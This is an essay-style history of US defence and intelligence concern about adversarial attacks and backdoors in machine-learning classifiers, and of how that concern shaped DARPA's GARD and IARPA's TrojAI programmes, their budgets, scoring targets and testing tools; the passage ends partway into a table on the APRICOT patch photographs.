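The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, paid for two workshops on the quality of machine-made analysis. More than 300 people registered for the first, on 9 and 10 August 2017, according to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017). Adversarial learning was one of its four themes, but the National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* lists only one 35-minute talk in the session on noisy and adversarial inputs. The agenda also lists a speaker from Project Maven in the opening session.

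Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, gave that talk. According to the National Academies' *Learning from Noisy, Adversarial Inputs*, he spoke mostly about using computer vision to find things in huge collections of images. Near the end he listed protection against attack among the subjects that needed more work. When Josyula Rao of IBM asked for details, Rodriguez said that adversaries could easily extract information from a trained model, that there was little economic incentive to work on the problem, and that more investment would help. Five weeks later, McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues (2017) organised an Army workshop in Palo Alto, the *ARO Workshop on Adversarial Learning*.

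By the end of 2018 the subject had become a central concern. The National Academies' *Workshop Statement of Task* said that the second meeting would follow up quality concerns from the first and explore how to deal with opponents who manipulate the inputs to analysis. Casola and Ali (2019) summarised the discussions, which took place in Berkeley on 11 and 12 December 2018, in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*.

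The sponsors had forged media in mind as well as deceived classifiers. David Isaacson, who opened the meeting for the director's office, spoke mainly about deepfakes (realistic fake videos and images made with machine learning) and said that Congress had noticed them. In the National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* for that meeting, the "Adversarial Attacks" session consists of two talks on detecting forged media. Official interest in "adversarial attacks" at the time is therefore not always evidence of concern about adversarial examples, which deceive classifiers rather than people.

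Rao and Anish Athalye of MIT did speak about attacks on classifiers. Rao told the intelligence agencies that the best methods of finding a backdoor required training data the defender could trust. He described an alternative, activation clustering, which compares the activity each training example produces inside the network. If the examples in one category fall into two distinct groups, the smaller group may be poisoned. But a user who downloads a finished network usually has no training examples.

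Athalye said that attacks were outpacing defences, but acknowledged that the evidence on whether real systems were at risk was contradictory. In one study, a classifier correctly recognised an altered image again after ordinary changes of the kind a camera might cause. But his own printed turtle had shown that an attacker could allow for such changes.

Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher who chaired the planning of both workshops, thought Athalye was too pessimistic. He cited a defence he had helped to invent, which scored 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. It was the one gradient-hiding defence that Athalye's team had only partly broken. A program that misreads almost half of all digits would be useless to most buyers, so this result is weak support for his view. He also argued that many of the problems could disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the software. This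 is reasonable for a single disputed photograph, but not for the agencies' mass of unwatched video.

The participants also disagreed about what researchers should work on. One thought that universities gave more credit for attacks than for defences. Another replied that journals and conferences had published many weak defences with "disingenuous messages", and that the field needed better attacks.

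At another meeting, described in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, Bo Li of the University of Illinois estimated that perhaps 90% of the defences then available would fail against an attacker who adapted to them. Nicolas Papernot, who had led the work on black-box attacks, was more hopeful. He said cryptography had made little progress until researchers formally defined what an attacker could do. He thought machine learning might follow the same path, since it too can largely be written as mathematics.

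### The briefing for Congress

In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service summarised these weaknesses for members of Congress and added two that had received less attention. The first was that software is easier to steal than hardware. A country that stole the plans of an F-35 fighter would need years to build one, but it could use and copy a stolen program at once. The second was that if every copy of a system has the same flaw, all of them can fail in the same way at the same time.

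The briefing also described how an MIT team had made a classifier label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter without access to the classifier's inner workings. According to the briefing, attackers could just as easily make it label a tank as an antelope. The MIT team's attack altered an image file, and the briefing did not mention that altering a real tank is much harder.

It also incorrectly described the carefully calculated change to the panda picture as "random distortion". It said that the classifier in the stop sign experiment was on a self-driving vehicle, when the researchers had built the classifier for the study. A member of Congress could have wrongly concluded that random noise caused the weakness, or that somebody had already fooled a working car.

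The briefing advised the department to protect its training data and teach operators to expect this kind of attack. It also pointed to a gap in testing. Department guidance already required autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", but nobody knew how to show that a neural network met this requirement, since testers cannot foresee everything an opponent might try.

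### Whether defence is a special case

The advisers gave three main reasons why the armed forces should worry more than companies do. One was that errors matter more in war than in commerce. JASON said that meeting 80% of a need is sometimes enough for commercial uses, but that many defence uses require the other 20% as well.

How much error is acceptable depends on the task. A program that miscounts cars in a drone video does less harm than a self-driving taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian. JASON thought that military safety standards for driverless vehicles might be somewhat lower than civilian ones, although the vehicles would have to cope with harder conditions. Sometimes the alternative to imperfect software is that nobody does the task. If nobody would otherwise watch a video, software that finds half the launchers in it is an improvement, provided that commanders do not conclude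 that there are no launchers when it finds none.

Identical failures are a better reason for concern. Suppose a launcher passes ten cameras, each watched by a different analyst with a one in ten chance of missing it. If the analysts' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. Ten copies of the same classifier would make much the same mistakes, so a disguise that fools one may well fool all ten. The true difference is smaller, because real analysts are not fully independent and the ten cameras would see the launcher from different angles, but it could still be very large.

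Another reason was that a military system always faces an opponent. But spam filters and virus scanners do too, and Matheny took his example of poisoned training data from malware detection. Companies had reasons to study such attacks, and by the time of the Berkeley workshop IBM had published a free set of tools for testing attacks and defences. Rodriguez's claim about economic incentives is therefore too broad, though it is more convincing for problems that few companies have, such as recognising rare weapons or reading radar images.

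The main difference between a foreign army and a spammer is that the army can wait. A spammer has to attack every day, and each attack gives the filter's designers new examples to learn from. An army can develop a disguise in peacetime, test it on its own models and save it for the first day of a war. The defenders may then have no examples of it when they most need them. They would also have no record of past attacks to help them judge how much to spend on protection.

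The last reason was that defence relied on commercial technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, some national security experts thought it irresponsible to duplicate company research when companies took their products 90% of the way to military use. In budget guidance, the White House told the Pentagon to look for research that the private sector could do more efficiently and to consider ending it. The work that companies left undone was likely to include making their products resistant to a hostile army. The 2018 National Defense Strategy also repeated Work's warning that rivals would have access to the same technology.

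This was the strongest of the three reasons, because experiments with transfer attacks and backdoors in public networks supported it. Theft of a secret model may matter less than the briefing for Congress implied, since secrecy made little difference in RAND's later test. Relying on open technology also has an advantage, because outsiders had found nearly all the weaknesses described here by studying public models and had published the results, so the Pentagon got the same warning as everyone else.

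### Avoiding exposed uses or adopting quickly

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that works on technology, drew the most restrictive conclusion. In a 2018 paper written mainly for the defence community, it advised armed forces to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary could supply or predictably influence the input, until researchers understood the attacks better and could defend against them. It wanted the technology kept out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work, and considered logistics, maintenance and defensive cyber security better places to begin. It also urged governments to fund open international research on making machine learning robust, and cited JASON's chapter on the "ilities" in support.

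This rule would have excluded Project Maven, because the people a drone films can change what it records. It also conflicts with EFF's own list of safer uses, which includes detecting malicious programs. Attackers directly supply the input to that software, and they have more practice at evading it than any army has at fooling a drone. Repairing equipment and moving supplies fit the rule much better.

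EFF and the officials also disagreed about how much protection a human decision gives. Rosenbach told the Harvard audience that keeping people in charge of lethal force had been an easy choice. He said that a sensitive strike needed four briefings and the approval of the defense secretary or the president, and that he could "barely get Siri to work". EFF objected to automation in which a program's recommendations shape people's choices, even if a person formally decides. Four briefings would give officials several chances to notice that a supposed launcher was a lorry, but nobody would brief them about a launcher that the software had missed.

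Most of the pressure, notably from China's plans, was instead to adopt new technology quickly. The 2017 National Security Strategy promised to reward agencies that "take risks and rapidly field emerging commercial technologies". The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that included heads of large technology companies, told the Pentagon that its problem was adopting innovations, not producing them. The Congressional Research Service reported that the department feared it would lose the advantage of being first if it moved too slowly.

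The same briefing also gave the case for caution. Units that rushed to field poorly understood systems could build up a "technical debt", in which each system adds little risk alone but the combined danger grows with every addition. Some experts thought it unethical to lower safety standards because a rival was moving faster. Matheny thought China's centralised push might lead to either a major success or a major failure.

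Later evidence supports neither side completely. RAND's tests suggest that printed patterns were not a good reason to avoid using classifiers on high-altitude drone video, so EFF's rule was too strict for Maven's first task. But no tests, by RAND or anyone else, had shown that relying on public networks of unknown origin was safe. Avoiding such networks would have slowed adoption much less than avoiding every input an enemy can influence.

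### Other governments and the use of attacks

Other governments said less in public. In Britain, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence recommended in April 2018 that the government support research into protecting data sets from sabotage, but its concern was cyber security in general rather than weapons. In its first artificial intelligence strategy, published in October 2021, NATO promised to protect its systems from manipulation and sabotage.

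China had the necessary expertise. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three parts of a 2017 contest, organised by researchers at Google, in attacking and defending image classifiers. Matheny said in the Belfer Center conversation that recent Chinese policy guidance set accuracy targets of 98% for speech recognition and 99% for image classifiers. A classifier could meet that target and still fail against every adversarial example. The Congressional Research Service reported that some experts expected China's haste to make its military systems less safe. It also noted that Russian officers and defence executives had doubts about trusting artificial intelligence with battlefield decisions. These are American accounts of what China and Russia were doing, and they do not show how much either country spent on the problem in secret.

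If a rival chose its classifiers for accuracy alone, the United States would have an opportunity to fool them. Officials rarely discussed this in public. The clearest hint came at the 2017 workshop, where, according to the National Academies, Rodriguez said that a lot of work was under way on both offence and defence. He did not say who was doing it or what the targets were. Attack and defence need much of the same research, because nobody can trust a defence until capable people have tried to break it. An agency that paid for open research on protecting American classifiers would therefore learn how to deceive foreign ones, and any foreign government that read the results could learn the same techniques.

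## How the concern became research funding

In 2019 DARPA and IARPA each invited researchers to apply for funding to protect learned classifiers. DARPA's GARD programme addressed attempts to deceive classifiers, and IARPA's TrojAI programme addressed backdoors. By then the Army had funded research on such attacks for at least four years, so the Defense Department had itself funded some of the work that alarmed its advisers.

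### How a programme starts

Most DARPA programmes begin with a programme manager, usually a scientist or engineer hired for a few years, who has an idea and must persuade the agency's leaders to pay for it. Fisher (2019) explained the process to fellow computer scientists in *Influencing DARPA*. The idea may come from the manager's own work, an earlier programme or a conversation with outside researchers. The manager presents it to the leaders in an hour-long session and must explain what the problem is, why existing methods are not good enough, why a new approach might work and how to measure progress. A manager who needs more evidence can first pay for a "seedling", a one- or two-year study costing less than $1 million.

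Outside researchers have the most influence on DARPA before it publishes anything. Its managers often sponsor an invitation-only workshop to help them plan a credible programme, according to RPI's *Specific DARPA Hints*, a page of advice for academics. DARPA also has a standing panel of 30 people from universities and companies, who warn it of possible technological surprises and run eight to ten workshops a year.

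The manager then writes a broad agency announcement, a US agency's public call for research proposals for a programme. The announcement sets out the goals, the requirements for each part of the work and the criteria for judging proposals. Around the same time the agency holds a proposers' day, where researchers can hear the manager's plans, ask questions and meet possible partners. Each proposal gets three full reviews, and a committee of government employees chooses the winners, known as performers. The manager reports to DARPA's leaders twice a year, and they can shrink or cancel a programme that is making no progress.

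For TrojAI, the Army and IARPA added a stage before full proposals. The Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) asked for concept papers with at most three pages of technical content. A government panel would rank these and invite only the best applicants to write full proposals. Those applicants would also receive each other's concept papers, without the budgets, in case they wanted to work together. The funded researchers were to work as one team and could submit software up to once a week to a separate group, which would test it on models the researchers had never seen.

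A manager proposing a programme on adversarial examples in 2018 could easily explain why existing methods were not good enough, because Athalye and colleagues had just broken most of the newest defences.

### Army money before 2017

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) showed how to calculate which few pixels of a handwritten digit an attacker should change. In 97% of attempts, they made a network read a digit as whichever other digit they chose, altering about 4% of the pixels on average. One of the six researchers, Ananthram Swami, worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which sponsored the project under an agreement for cyber security research.

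The same Army agreement supported at least four related papers. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation, a prominent defence, and *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) tried to improve it. The other two were *Transferability in Machine Learning* and Papernot and colleagues' paper on black-box attacks against commercial services, whose attack also defeated defensive distillation.

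The award was a cooperative agreement, in which government staff take a substantial part in the work. This is probably why an Army scientist was a co-author. A grant from the Army Research Office also supported the black-box attack and the 2017 paper, and Papernot held a Google fellowship.

Both Army award numbers contain "13", for the 2013 fiscal year, which ended that September. Szegedy and colleagues did not report adversarial examples in neural networks until December, so the Army was not responding to their discovery. It was paying for cyber security research in general, and the researchers turned to neural networks after the discovery. Army officials may still have had some attacks on machine learning in mind, since researchers had been studying how to defeat spam filters for about a decade.

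In their introduction, the researchers behind the 2015 attack mentioned spam, software that screens out inappropriate pictures, and a driverless car that misreads a stop sign. They did not present the attack as a military problem.

Other early work had similar support. In his thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, Mahmood Sharif, who had led the research on printed glasses, acknowledged a Defense Department grant for university research on cyber deception, an award from the National Security Agency and a gift from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. He also acknowledged civilian funding from the National Science Foundation, Google and Nvidia.

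### The Palo Alto workshop

On 14 September 2017 the Army Research Office brought many of these researchers together in Palo Alto. Three of the seven organisers, Patrick McDaniel, Somesh Jha and Swami, had worked on the 2015 attack. The others were Dan Boneh, Kamalika Chaudhuri, David Evans and Dawn Song, all university computer scientists. The seven speakers were Ian Goodfellow, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Papernot, Aleksander Mądry, Song, Evans and Tian Pham of the Army Research Laboratory, the only one from the government.

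Goodfellow opened with an overview, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (2017). His examples were mostly civilian, such as spam, fake restaurant reviews and password guessing, and one slide had only the title "AI for geopolitics?". He was fairly hopeful about defences. He told the audience that even strong white-box attacks had not pushed the error rate of Mądry's digit network above 12%, and pointed them to an open challenge to break the network.

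In the afternoon the participants split into discussion groups, where the organisers allowed no presentations. The first three groups discussed privacy, fairness, and how to measure and achieve resilience. The next three discussed automated cyber defence, attacks on training, and programs that learn by trial and error against an opponent. In their opening slides, McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues' *Welcome* (2017), the organisers asked how accurate and resilient machine learning could ultimately be, which weaknesses were general and which came from particular techniques, and which countermeasures were likely to work in practice. They planned to write a short statement afterwards, the kind of document a programme manager needs, setting out the main research challenges and the most important applications.

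The workshop's organisers thanked Cliff Wang of the Army Research Office, "who has tirelessly supported this workshop". Twenty months later, the TrojAI announcement listed Wang as the Army's programme manager, alongside Jeff Alstott, who ran the programme for IARPA. Boneh had led the workshop's discussion of attacks on training, which became TrojAI's subject. The announcement also cites research by Boneh, Mądry, Song and Goodfellow.

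This shows that the official handling TrojAI for the Army already knew the field and its leading researchers. It is weaker evidence that the workshop led to the programme. Wang may have been the contact simply because such research was his job. The papers on backdoors that the announcement cites nearly all date from 2018 or later, and IARPA could have drawn the idea from them without the Palo Alto workshop.

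### From AI Next to the calls of 2019

On 7 September 2018, a year after the workshop, DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a campaign that DARPA (2018) described as an investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programmes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* reported that it would run for five years and include all the agency's spending on artificial intelligence. DARPA already had 80 programmes related to artificial intelligence, out of about 250, so much of the $2 billion was not new money.

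"Adversarial AI" was one of the campaign's five areas. In *AI Next Campaign*, DARPA explained that machine learning systems were "easily duped" by altered inputs that would not fool a person, and that an opponent could also corrupt their training data. Walker said DARPA would take on problems that were too risky for industry or not profitable enough in the short term. Rodriguez had made a similar point about economic incentives at the intelligence agencies' workshop in 2017.

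On 3 October 2018, in the slides *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, DARPA's deputy director listed adversarial AI among the subjects on which the agency would publish calls over the next 12 months (Highnam, 2018).

DARPA's call on adversarial AI came four months later. In its description of the programme, GARD, DARPA said the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" because defences might be much harder to develop than attacks (quoted in Route Fifty, *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, January 2019). The field had become more pessimistic since Goodfellow's talk, probably because of the broken defences of 2018. DARPA scheduled the proposers' day for 6 February (Smith, *DARPA Announces Proposers Day for GARD*). It announced the programme to the public on the same day (DARPA, 2019) and published the formal call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), six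 days later.

Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first programme manager, said in the announcement that the reason for the programme was that "in a very real way, we've rushed ahead" with machine learning while paying little attention to its weaknesses. Space Daily reprinted the announcement as *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*. DARPA again used the example of a self-driving car and an altered stop sign rather than a military system.

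The Army Research Office published the TrojAI call on 2 May 2019. Concept papers were due by the end of May and full proposals by 25 July, and the agencies planned to choose the research teams by 1 September. IARPA was also preparing SAILS, its programme on models that leak their training data. Within a year of the AI Next announcement, the two agencies had programmes under way or in preparation for all three weaknesses Matheny described at Harvard.

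### The working group on adversarial AI

Officials also tried to coordinate the separate agencies' research, which still had only loose central oversight in 2018. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) described a new Adversarial AI Working Group for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Shipp, Clouse and their five colleagues worked for Army research centres, the National Security Agency, the military academy at West Point and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up to spread AI through the armed forces. The working group was meant to share results, avoid duplicated work and find users for the programmes' research.

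It chose three initial topics. The first was how resistance to attack relates to other qualities that make a system trustworthy, such as fairness and privacy. The second was the security of the whole system, from data collection to daily use, because Shipp and colleagues thought researchers were concentrating too much on the model. The third was which kinds of machine learning are vulnerable to which attacks. For example, a program that learns what normal activity on a computer network looks like is vulnerable to a "boiling frog" attack, in which the intruder makes the training data stranger so gradually that the program comes to accept an intrusion as normal.

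Shipp and colleagues credited DARPA and IARPA with leading the field but pointed to large gaps. Most defences that worked well on images and spam had limited success at protecting computer networks. Researchers had done too little to develop ways of testing a model's security, or to work out which defence suits which risk. No one had established how often an attack that works in the laboratory would do harm in practice. The agencies had therefore begun paying for defences before they could measure the danger. This is normal for early research, but it makes it hard to judge whether they were spending the right amount.

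### What the public budgets show

Public figures for the new programmes are patchy. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* reports that the University of Maryland received $3.1 million for four years of work on GARD, or about $775,000 a year for a team led by six professors. The chip company Intel, which led another team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, said only that its four-year award was "multimillion-dollar". I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) dates Intel's announcement to 10 April 2020, nearly 14 months after the call. For GARD as a whole, the Pentagon requested $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

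IARPA's budget is secret, but the TrojAI announcement described plans to fund 8 to 10 senior researchers for a fifth of their time, and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers a year. Salaries and computing for a group of that size would probably cost a few million dollars a year.

DARPA's budget request of March 2019 shows how its wider spending was changing. The figures below are in millions of dollars. The first two lines come from its applied research budget and the third from its basic research budget, *Defense Research Sciences* (2019).

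| Budget line | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and human-machine symbiosis | 69.2 | 96.9 | 161.2 |
| Cyber security | 262.4 | 255.9 | 258.9 |
| Mathematics and computer sciences | 174.7 | 188.6 | 220.8 |

The artificial intelligence line more than doubled in two years, while the cyber security line hardly changed. The 2019 figure includes $25 million that Congress added. None of the increase in the artificial intelligence line was for GARD, which was funded from elsewhere in DARPA's budget. The request divides the whole $161.2 million for 2020 among eight other programmes, including one to make software explain its answers, one to combine data from different sources automatically and one to help analysts follow complicated chains of events.

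Assured Autonomy was the closest of the eight. It funded research into ways to guarantee that vehicles and other machines that learn would behave safely in unfamiliar conditions. Its budget rose from $15.7 million in 2018 to a requested $25.6 million in 2020. An opponent can create unfamiliar conditions, so some of that work could help against attacks, but the programme's main purpose was safety.

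### The claim that security got less than 1%

Matheny thought the sums were far too small. By September 2019 he had left IARPA and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. On 4 September he told an intelligence conference that less than 1% of the money for AI research and development was going to security, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. He said owners of ordinary computer systems were still paying to correct weaknesses from the 1980s or earlier, and warned that the same neglect of AI security could cost billions of dollars again.

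The report of his talk gives no source for the figure. It does not say whether he meant US government spending or all spending, including that of companies, or what he counted as security. Assured Autonomy alone accounted for 18% of DARPA's artificial intelligence line in 2019, so counting it as security research would give a very different figure. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a later study from Matheny's centre, CSET, found that even estimates of military research spending on artificial intelligence as a whole depend on definitions and measures.

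A rough calculation suggests that the claim was plausible for the government in 2019 but may not have stayed true of DARPA. AI Next averaged about $400 million a year, so 1% would be $4 million. In 2019, GARD had only just begun and TrojAI had not yet chosen the teams it would fund. GARD probably later exceeded $4 million a year by itself, since the $10 million requested for its last year would be 2.5% of AI Next's annual average.

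The answer is less clear for the whole government. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) put the federal research budget for artificial intelligence at $1.8 billion for 2023, so 1% would be $18 million. GARD and TrojAI together might have come close to that. The 2023 total included new reporting from the Defense Department, so anyone who calculated a percentage in 2019 had less complete figures.

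The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the technology, reached a similar view in its final report of March 2021. It concluded that developers had mostly treated protecting these systems as an afterthought and that research on protection was underfunded. Matheny was one of the commissioners, so the report does not independently support his estimate.

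### Rival explanations for the funding

The dates and the agencies' own statements suggest that concern about attacks led to GARD and TrojAI. But an agency always has to name a problem when it asks for money, and the programmes could have had other causes.

The growth of DARPA's artificial intelligence budget probably made GARD easier to fund, since a new programme did not have to displace an old one. AI Next promised several new calls within a year, and GARD was one of them. Growth would explain why DARPA was starting programmes in 2019, but not why it chose this subject. Adversarial AI was among AI Next's five areas from the start, and Highnam named it before the call. DARPA could also have afforded GARD without any increase, since a programme costing $10 million a year would take about 0.3% of the agency's $3.4 billion budget.

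Another possibility is that researchers described their existing work in military terms to get defence money. They stood to gain from official concern. In May 2017 three academics, including Papernot, warned in FCW (2017), a magazine for federal technology managers, that attackers could fool government systems and reconstruct the data behind them. Papernot recommended testing models with cleverhans, a free tool he had helped to write, and Dumitras, another of the three, said better defences would need more basic research.

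Yet the researchers used few military terms in public. The Maryland team planned to study copyright-detection software and automated stock trading programs. Its leader, Tom Goldstein, said he knew of nobody who had examined the security of machine learning in those uses. Intel called adversarial attacks "rare" when it announced its own award. The proposals may have used more military terms, since applicants had to show that their work was relevant to DARPA.

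Much of the work would have continued without the agencies' funding. Goldstein's team was building on its earlier research, and Mądry and others had made progress without GARD. The agencies added independent testing. In both programmes, separate evaluations let outsiders try each team's methods, which university groups seldom organise for themselves. After the failures of 2018, this was probably the most useful thing to pay for, and it suggests that the agencies wanted to do more than continue existing projects.

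DARPA's leaders evidently shared Siegelmann's interest in GARD, since they kept the programme going after Siegelmann, who started it, had left. DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses* stated that a programme typically ends when its manager leaves. But by 2020 Shipp and colleagues were naming Bruce Draper as GARD's manager, and the programme continued until 2024.

The concern therefore probably determined the purpose of the funding, while growing budgets helped determine its timing. The Army's general funding for cyber security had also supported some of the experiments that worried officials, and their worry then led to programmes devoted to the vulnerability of machine learning.

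Secret spending could change this account. IARPA does not publish its budget, and some of DARPA's work is classified. A secret test showing that a fielded military classifier was easy to fool might have mattered more to DARPA's leaders than any published paper, and the agency could still have used a stop sign as its public example. The public totals would also omit any secret funding for attacks on foreign classifiers. Matheny, a former director of IARPA, had presumably seen classified budgets but could not have revealed them at a public conference, so his figure does not show how much the agencies were spending in secret.

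## DARPA's programme on deceived classifiers

GARD was an attempt to find defences that would still work after an attacker changed methods. By the time it ended in 2024, it had produced free testing tools, which the Pentagon's artificial intelligence office took over. DARPA does not seem to have said publicly whether any of the defences met its targets.

### What DARPA asked for

In its call for proposals, DARPA described an arms race that the defenders were losing. Attackers needed less and less knowledge of their targets, while most defences worked only against the attacks they were designed to stop. DARPA considered adversarial training promising but slow, and noted that it protects only against the kind of altered input used in training. DARPA also mentioned theoretical research suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks might be inevitable.

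DARPA wanted a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and realistic scenarios in which to test them. It would not fund projects aimed only at specific attacks. Siegelmann took inspiration from the immune system, which she described in DARPA's launch statement as something that "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack".

The scenarios would vary the attacker's knowledge and computing power, and whether the attacker changed a digital file, a physical object or the training data. Nearly all research until then had used still images, so each team also had to choose sound or video. DARPA knew of no published attack on a sound classifier that worked through a real microphone.

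The plan covered 48 months, and the tests would become harder in each of three phases. For the first 12 months, a defence would have to protect a classifier that used one camera or microphone. For the next 18 months, the classifier would use several sensors of the same kind, and the defence would have to protect it against combinations of attacks. In the last 18 months, the defence could combine different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a depth sensor, and collect more data when something looked wrong, but the attackers would have full knowledge of the model. RAND later recommended comparing different sensors too.

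### Builders, testers and exclusions

Organisations that DARPA paid to develop theories or defences could not also build the testbed, the software for trying them out. A government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests, with a main evaluation near the end of each phase and a less formal one around the middle. At least one scenario in each phase had to use the physical world. These rules addressed a problem that Athalye and colleagues had exposed in 2018, when they broke defences that had done well in their inventors' own tests.

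DARPA's rule against teams inventing new attacks for their research may also have made the tests too easy. The testbed's builder would supply published attacks, add others as they appeared, and adapt them to the scenarios where necessary. Athalye's team had succeeded by fitting its methods to each defence. Even with a published method such as averaging over random changes, an attacker has to work out where the randomness enters a particular defence. If the evaluators ran the attacks from their library without fitting them to each defence, a weak defence could have scored well.

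DARPA also excluded military data and attacks on military and other government systems. It described GARD as basic research and said the scenarios would not imitate any particular system in service. These limits made the work easier to share, but even a perfect score would not have shown that the software analysing drone video was safe. The programme also excluded model inversion, ordinary cyber security and random noise. DARPA left out noise on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that chance would almost never produce.

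### How DARPA scored a defence

Both of GARD's main scores use four measurements of accuracy, each the percentage of inputs that a model gets right:

- N is the accuracy of an undefended model when nobody attacks it.
- P is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with a standard defence, such as Mądry's adversarial training.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

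The Defense Figure of Merit, or recovery score, is

(M − P) / (N − P)

It measures how much of the accuracy lost to the attack the new defence restores. A useless defence scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, or comparison score, is

(M − P) / (B − P)

This divides the accuracy restored by the new defence by the accuracy restored by the standard one, so anything above 1 is an improvement. DARPA wanted every defence to exceed these values:

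| Input | Score | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Recovery | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Images | Comparison | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sound and video | Recovery | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Sound and video | Comparison | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose an image classifier is right 90% of the time without an attack and 10% of the time under attack. A standard defence raises accuracy under attack to 40%, and a new one raises it to 72%. The new defence recovers 62 of the 80 percentage points lost, a recovery score of 0.775. The standard defence recovers 30 points, so the comparison score is 62/30, or 2.07. Both scores meet the phase two targets.

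But this defence could not reach the phase three target even if it were perfect. It would then recover all 80 points, for a comparison score of 80/30, or 2.67, when DARPA wanted more than 3. In general, a score above 3 is possible only if the standard defence recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a score above 100, the final target for sound and video, only if it recovers less than 1%. In this example, a score above 100 would require the standard defence to be right less than 10.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a model with no defence.

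DARPA may have expected standard defences to be nearly useless for sound and video, since so few people had worked on them. But it already had evidence that the target was too high for images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ordinary network classified 95.2% of images correctly without an attack, and Mądry's classified 45.8% correctly under attack. If the attack reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, the highest possible comparison score is 95.2/45.8, or 2.08. To exceed the phase two target of 2, a new defence would have to classify more than 91.6% of attacked images correctly.

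The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey classified 75.28% of images correctly. The same arithmetic gives it a recovery score of 0.79 and a comparison score of 1.64, so it would meet one of the two phase two targets for images and neither of the phase three targets. This shows how ambitious the targets were, but not how DARPA's own teams performed, because DARPA planned to use larger images and more complicated attacks.

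The recovery score also penalises a defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Mądry's network classified 87.3% of them correctly, so it could not have reached the final target of 0.95 even if attacks had no effect on it.

DARPA's rules don't make clear what share of the samples had to reach the targets. Scores change with the sample of inputs, so DARPA asked for the whole spread of results and said the targets must be "in the 90th percentile". Read literally, this means that only the best tenth of the samples had to reach them, but DARPA may have meant nine tenths, which is far harder.

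In addition to these two scores, DARPA intended to judge each defence by how much computing time and energy it used, what kinds of mistake it made and how much an attacker needed to know to beat it. A defence could meet its targets and still need too much computing time or energy to be practical.

### The teams and their tools

Intel and Georgia Tech started with object detectors. Their researchers looked for "coherence" in space, time and meaning, because an attack may leave a scene that does not make sense, such as a car that turns into a bird for one frame of a video. The University of Maryland led another team.

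The programme's most visible products came from the teams that built its tests. In December 2021 DARPA released a collection of free tools from Google Research, IBM, the University of Chicago, MITRE and Two Six Technologies (DARPA, 2021). The central one is Armory, a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario. Users can change the scenario and repeat the test, so a defence is less likely to pass only because one setting happened to suit it.

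Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that IBM started in 2018, as VentureBeat's *When is ART useful* recounts. IBM then developed it further with GARD's support. The Linux Foundation, which has hosted the project since July 2020, lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. The modules also cover model theft and the recovery of training data, which GARD left out.

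Google contributed a set of "test dummies", defences known to be broken. Each uses a common idea, and students have to work out why it fails. Bruce Draper, who had taken over from Siegelmann, said researchers often believed that a defence would work against many attacks and then found that a minor variation defeated it. He wanted the field to copy cryptography, where people publish their methods and let others try to break them. Carlini and Wagner had been breaking published defences since 2016, but the tools made this easier for people without their experience.

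### Patches photographed by volunteers

The other item in the collection was APRICOT, a set of photographs for testing defences against printed patches. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues made it at MITRE and describe it in *APRICOT* (2019). They designed 60 patches, each about 10 inches across, to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple, a cat or a person. In the summer of 2019 they gave the patches to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, from whatever distance and angle they liked. The set contains 1,011 pictures, and the patch usually covers about 2% of the image.

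Most earlier experimenters had controlled the conditions, so this was a fairer test of how a patch performs in a scene that nobody has arranged. The researchers first pasted the patches into image files, then compared the results with those from the photographs. The table gives the share of pictures in which each patch fooled the detector it was designed for.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
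|---|---|---|---|---|
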